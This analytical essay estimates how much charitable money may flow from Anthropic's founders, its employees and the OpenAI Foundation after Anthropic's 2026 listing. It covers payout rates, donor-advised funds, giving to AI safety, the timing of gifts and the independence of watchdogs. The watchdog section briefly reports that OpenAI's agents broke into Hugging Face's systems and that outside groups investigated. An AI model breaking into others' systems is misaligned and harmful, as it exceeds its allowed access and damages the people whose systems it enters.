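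Ransohoff overestimated the founders' stake and underestimated the price. Each founder owns about 1.3% of Anthropic, worth roughly $20 billion at the offer price, according to Forbes figures cited in *Anthropic IPO Listing LIVE Updates* (Financial Express, 2026). The 80% they have pledged therefore comes to $112 billion together. At the last private price, it was worth nearly $80 billion (Sataua, *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, 2026).

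The founders can still change their minds. Anthropic's prospectus calls the pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent and leaves the timing, amounts and recipients open, according to Faisal's *Anthropic Founders' $112 Billion Giving Pledge Isn't Legally Binding, Filings Show* (2026). Anthropic itself has made a firmer commitment by setting aside 846.8 million shares, about 5% of the company, for a new Public Benefit Fund. Ransohoff's estimate did not include these shares.

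OpenAI is still private. Its last completed funding round, in March, valued it at $852 billion. In September it sought $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion, but investors were less interested than it had expected. It now wants up to $20 billion at $1.25 trillion. The round had not closed by 1 December, and OpenAI has moved its listing to the first half of 2027. Two investors thought it might have to list below $1.25 trillion if markets were weak (Stephan, *Finanzierungsprobleme werfen Fragen zum OpenAI-IPO auf*, 2026).

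The table uses Anthropic's offer price. The cautious column uses OpenAI's March price and Ransohoff's employee figure unchanged. The generous column uses the price OpenAI is seeking and raises the employee figure in line with Anthropic's valuation.

| Source of money | May | December, cautious | December, generous |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | $220B | $222B | $325B |
| Anthropic founders' pledge | $90B | $112B | $112B |
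| Anthropic employees | $60B | $60B | $100B |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | – | $70B | $70B |
| **Total** | **$370B** | **$464B** | **$607B** |

These figures are all asset values, and most of the owners have not sold any shares. Many Anthropic employees can't sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*.

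### How fast will the owners spend it?

The payout rate, meaning the share of the assets that reaches charities each year, matters more than the share price.

| Payout rate | From $370B | From $464B | From $607B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (Ransohoff's assumption) | $37B | $46B | $61B |
| 5% (legal minimum for private foundations) | $18.5B | $23B | $30B |
| 1.5% (what wealthy people have tended to give) | $5.6B | $7.0B | $9.1B |

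Ransohoff chose 10% because foundations pay out 5–9% a year on average and donor-advised funds 20–25%. She adds that annual giving would approach $100 billion if both companies doubled in value and the donors spent 15%.

In July 2026 Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, debated her estimate with Rob Reich, a political theorist at Stanford University. The magazine Asterisk, which Coefficient helps fund, hosted the discussion and published it as *What should we do about all this AI money?* Berger thought $400 billion in assets and a 10% payout were reasonable as rough numbers, but he had three caveats:

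- Both inputs depend on two volatile companies and on donors who have never given on this scale, so the range of outcomes is much wider than a single figure of $40 billion a year suggests.
- Even $40 billion would add less than 10% to US charitable giving, which is around $600 billion a year. It is about as much as the US government cut from foreign aid in 2025. Spending it would be like building five more Gates Foundations, which is difficult but has a precedent.
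- Ransohoff wrote from a Silicon Valley point of view and stressed the need for new organisations. Berger thinks many existing charities could appeal to these donors. He makes an exception for AI, where he expects historically large increases in giving.

Reich thought the estimate could be far too high or far too low. Wealthy people have tended to give about 1% or 1.5% of their wealth a year, and wealth advisers encourage them to put money into accounts and foundations that spend it slowly. But many of these donors believe that AI will transform the world within 10 or 20 years. If they expect abundance that leaves fewer causes in need of charity, or a catastrophe that money could help prevent, they have a strong reason to spend much more than 10% a year.

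So far the evidence favours Reich's low case. The OpenAI Foundation has the largest pool, but the grants it approved in 2026 came to about 0.6% of its assets. If it spent its promised $25 billion evenly over ten years, it would spend about 1.1% of its stake a year at OpenAI's March valuation. As a public charity it has no minimum payout. Berger suspects it will eventually become a private foundation, which would have to pay out 5% of its assets a year, or about $11 billion.

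Earlier promises by the very rich also give reason for doubt. Signatories of the 2010 Giving Pledge promised to give away most of their fortunes, but *AI is creating a new wave of philanthropists* (Allardice and Goldberg, 2026), written by the heads of two charities that work with wealthy donors, calls the follow-through "underwhelming". Geneva Global's *Surfing the Third Wave of Philanthropy* (2026), written by a philanthropy adviser, describes hearing similar excitement every few years, first about the Giving Pledge and then about donor-advised funds, and expects less change this time than enthusiasts do.

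In one online discussion, a sceptic offered to bet at even odds that Dario Amodei would donate less than $1 billion before June 2027. Others replied that Amodei had given GiveWell $10,000 for 2009, when he was a graduate student, and that his sister Daniela is active on GiveWell's board. That history makes the founders more promising donors than the average billionaire, but a gift of shares would be much better evidence that they will give.

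### The dispute over donor-advised funds

Much of the employees' money will probably go into donor-advised funds. Anthropic works with companies that run them, and wealth advisers are marketing them to its staff. Reich calls these funds "a scandal", because they have no minimum payout and the company holding the money earns fees for as long as the money stays in the fund.

Berger doesn't rank donor-advised funds among the worst problems with US charity law. He thinks the tax breaks for donating shares that have risen in value, and the larger deductions that top earners receive, do more to favour the rich. He also believes the funds pay out about 20% a year, far more than the 5% typical of private foundations.

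Reich accepts that industry reports show average payouts of 15–20%, but nobody publishes figures for individual accounts, so the average can hide accounts that pay out nothing. Suppose Anthropic's employees put $60 billion into these funds, and half of it pays out at 40% a year while the other half pays nothing. The average is 20%, and charities receive $12 billion in the first year, but $30 billion sits untouched.

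Some of the payout also doesn't reach the charities that do the work. Allardice and Goldberg say a substantial part goes from one donor-advised fund to another. Both run organisations that would benefit if donors gave sooner, but they are right about the incentive. Fidelity, the largest provider, has earned more than $1 billion over the past five years from running its charitable arm.

Still, employees can't take back money they have given to these funds, while a founder can withdraw a pledge at any time. The employees' money may reach charities late, but it has to go to them eventually.

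Reich suggests that anyone who uses such a fund should commit to paying out 10–20% a year. He thinks many wealthy donors want to give effectively, spend everything in their lifetimes and avoid employing a large staff, but can usually manage only two of the three. To achieve all three, he suggests giving through an intermediary such as Coefficient, which already has about 180 staff. Berger expects donors to give well under half of the new money on Coefficient's advice, since the OpenAI Foundation will make its own decisions.

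### How much might reach AI safety and governance?

No one knows how much would go to AI safety and governance, because the founders and most employees haven't said what they will fund. The table multiplies the three flows from Ransohoff's $370 billion by three possible shares.

| Share for AI safety | If donors give $5.6B a year | $18.5B a year | $37B a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $0.3B | $0.9B | $1.9B |
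| 13% | $0.7B | $2.4B | $4.8B |
| 35% | $1.9B | $6.5B | $13B |

The 13% is the share of the $1 billion the OpenAI Foundation approved in 2026 that it plans to grant for AI resilience, or $130 million. Only part of that programme concerns AI models themselves, so the share for AI safety in the narrow sense is smaller. The 35% is roughly the share of all the money Coefficient directed in 2025 that it committed to technical AI safety, security and field-building. Coefficient has worked on AI risk for a decade, so most new donors will probably give a smaller share. The 5% is a guess.

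Early signs suggest the money could go to several causes. Charities working on global health and animal welfare also hope for gifts from Anthropic's staff. According to KSL, the US treasury secretary said at least one co-founder would soon donate to a government savings programme for children. Anthropic itself has committed $200 million to work with the Gates Foundation and $150 million to place 1,000 fellows in nonprofits, according to TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*.

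The highest result in the table is more than 40 times the lowest. The middle result, $2.4 billion a year, would more than double the $1.85 billion in Manifund's table for 2026, but the evidence for it is no better than for the other results.

### Should a donor give now or wait?

If a lot of new money is coming, a dollar given before it arrives should do more good than a dollar given afterwards. The next table shows how much more, assuming the money arrives within two years, returns are logarithmic and other funders keep giving $1.85 billion. The last column is the yearly investment return that would make up for waiting.

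| New money for AI safety each year | Value of a dollar in two years, compared with now | Yearly return needed to justify waiting |
|---|---|---|
| $0.3B | 86% | 8% |
| $2.4B | 44% | 52% |
| $13B | 12% | 183% |

In the first row, an ordinary portfolio of shares might earn enough to justify waiting. In the other rows, waiting makes sense only if the donor expects to learn something very valuable in the meantime.

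Coefficient has chosen to spend faster, partly because organisations need time to grow. Berger adds that filling the best funding gaps now matters more because fewer may remain once other donors arrive. Coefficient applied the same reasoning outside AI in July, when it raised its commitment to GiveWell to $1 billion, partly because it expected considerably more money for global health later. TNW reported that Coefficient called the increase a one-off surge.

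GiveDirectly, a charity that sends cash to poor households through mobile phones, is one example of such preparation. It can't reach more people quickly unless they have phones, so in 2026 it raised money to build a supply chain for phones costing about $15 each. An AI testing group would have to start preparing even earlier, because it may take years to train the researchers who will supervise a larger staff.

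Preparing for money that may never come is risky. When the FTX Future Fund appeared, people left their jobs to start AI safety projects, and after it collapsed, more people were competing for roughly the old amount of money. A donor who had kept some money in reserve could have rescued the best of those projects. A donor who gives early can reduce the same risk by paying for two or three years of work at once, so that an organisation doesn't hire people based on someone else's promise.

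When to give also depends on the kind of work. Anthropic shareholders may well pay for research on how AI models behave, so a donor who likes that research should give before they do. They are much less likely to pay for a campaign to halt AI development, so that work may stay short of money however rich they become, and a donor who supports it loses less by waiting.

For most donors who want to fund research, giving soon seems better than waiting. If even a modest part of the new wealth reaches the field, they would need an exceptional investment return to gain from waiting. If that never happens, giving early costs them little more than an ordinary return.

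### Money that falls with AI shares

Anthropic's shares reached $115 on their first day of trading but had fallen to $87.64 by the close on 23 November. That fall reduced the value of the founders' pledge by about $37 billion, as much as the whole yearly flow in Ransohoff's estimate.

Larger falls are common after big listings. The investment adviser Truist studied 32 of the largest ever and found that more than half of the stocks dropped by at least 50% at some point in their first year, according to Ya Libnan's *Anthropic set for Nasdaq trading debut after completing largest IPO in history* (2026). If Anthropic's shares fell to half the offer price, the founders' pledge would be worth $56 billion and the Public Benefit Fund $35 billion.

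TNW warned that a fall in AI share prices would leave less money to examine AI companies just when the need for it grew. That could happen after a serious accident, if investors sold their shares while the public demanded more investigations. A fall caused by slower AI progress would do less harm.

Coefficient's money comes mostly from a Facebook fortune, so it offers some protection if Anthropic's share price falls. The protection is limited, because worries about AI spending pushed down shares in Meta, Facebook's parent company, in the autumn of 2026, along with those of Google and Nvidia. Charities would be safer if donors gave them shares they could sell at once, since a charity holding cash or bonds no longer depends on Anthropic's price. Employees can't give many such shares before spring, and the founders have to weigh giving them against keeping a large stake in their company.

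### Can AI wealth pay for independent watchdogs?

The Hugging Face incident in July shows how these arrangements already work. After OpenAI's agents broke into the company's systems, OpenAI brought in two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research. Two METR researchers and Redwood's chief scientist spent six days at OpenAI's offices. Coefficient had granted Redwood about $36.6 million the previous November. Coefficient's main donors, Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, were early investors in Anthropic, OpenAI's closest rival.

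Nothing suggests that this affected the findings. But if Anthropic's founders and employees also become major funders, a group that investigates Anthropic could depend on people whose wealth would shrink if it found a serious problem.

Critics worry even more about which groups would exist at all. They expect Anthropic's shareholders to favour technical research that helps companies build AI safely over campaigns against building it, and not to fund people who consider Anthropic as reckless as its competitors. This seems likely even if every donor is sincere, because most people who joined Anthropic believe that a careful company should build advanced AI.

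Some organisations, including Astralis and METR, refuse money from AI companies to protect themselves. This policy will become harder to apply as more of the companies' wealth becomes philanthropy. A ban on company money doesn't necessarily cover a former employee's personal gift. Gifts from donor-advised funds can also be anonymous, so the recipient may not know that the money came from AI shares.

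Berger told Smith that Coefficient is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation" and doesn't share the two companies' leaders' personal stakes in their rivalry. Coefficient's policy of donating its new AI shares to a malaria charity is meant to keep its judgement separate from its investments. Berger also pointed out that government AI safety institutes have struggled to keep their staff, and he thinks philanthropists can train people whom regulators later hire.

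These protections work best when the watchdog can survive losing the donor. If a group gets 80% of its budget from one funder and has to renew the grant every year, its managers will think about the funder's reaction however careful the rules are. A group with several funders from different industries and a grant that covers the next two years can publish a damaging report without risking its next payroll. The new wealth could help by adding donors, but many of them would own shares in the same company.

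### Should private wealth steer public decisions?

Reich regards large-scale philanthropy as a form of power, because it uses private assets to influence public life. He says power in a democracy calls for scrutiny, however generous the donor. He thinks philanthropists have a legitimate role in paying for slow or risky experiments that governments and markets avoid. But he thinks that if an experiment succeeds, philanthropists should present it to the public and let a legislature decide whether to expand it.

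Berger came to philanthropy by asking what he owed to other people, and he sees a billionaire's gift as the same kind of act as a gift of a few hundred dollars. He thinks that asking donors to publicly justify every gift leaves people too little room to act on their own idea of a good world.

He also argues that democracies neglect people who can't vote in them. A malaria vaccine mostly helps people who have no vote in US elections and too little money to attract drug companies. Similarly, the people who would gain most from new housing in a city often don't live there yet.

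Reich answers that a belief about what is good doesn't entitle anyone to tax subsidies or influence over public institutions. He imagines Bill Gates watching a documentary about a foreign school curriculum while exercising, liking it, and launching a pilot programme in American schools. Reich says he also has ideas about education when he exercises, but lacks the money to try them on other people's children. He partly agrees with Berger about poor countries, but thinks lasting solutions there also need a working state.

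AI safety fits both arguments imperfectly. A philanthropist who pays for better tests of AI models is close to Reich's ideal if a regulator can examine the tests and decide whether to require them. Paying for staff in legislators' offices is harder to defend by his standard, because it affects the decision itself. He warns that donors come closer to plutocracy as they try to change public policy, and he counts partisan spending as political giving rather than philanthropy.

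Berger's point about people without votes applies to those outside the United States, who have no say in how American companies build AI. It is less persuasive when applied to Americans, since two-thirds of voters in the 2026 exit poll already thought AI would do more harm than good. Regulation has public support in the United States, though the industry has more money to spend opposing it.

The public also pays for part of these gifts. Berger says tax breaks can give a donor in the top bracket a subsidy of nearly two to one, while someone who doesn't itemise deductions gets nothing. If Anthropic's founders donate their shares, the US government will give up a great deal of tax revenue, and the founders will choose where the money goes.
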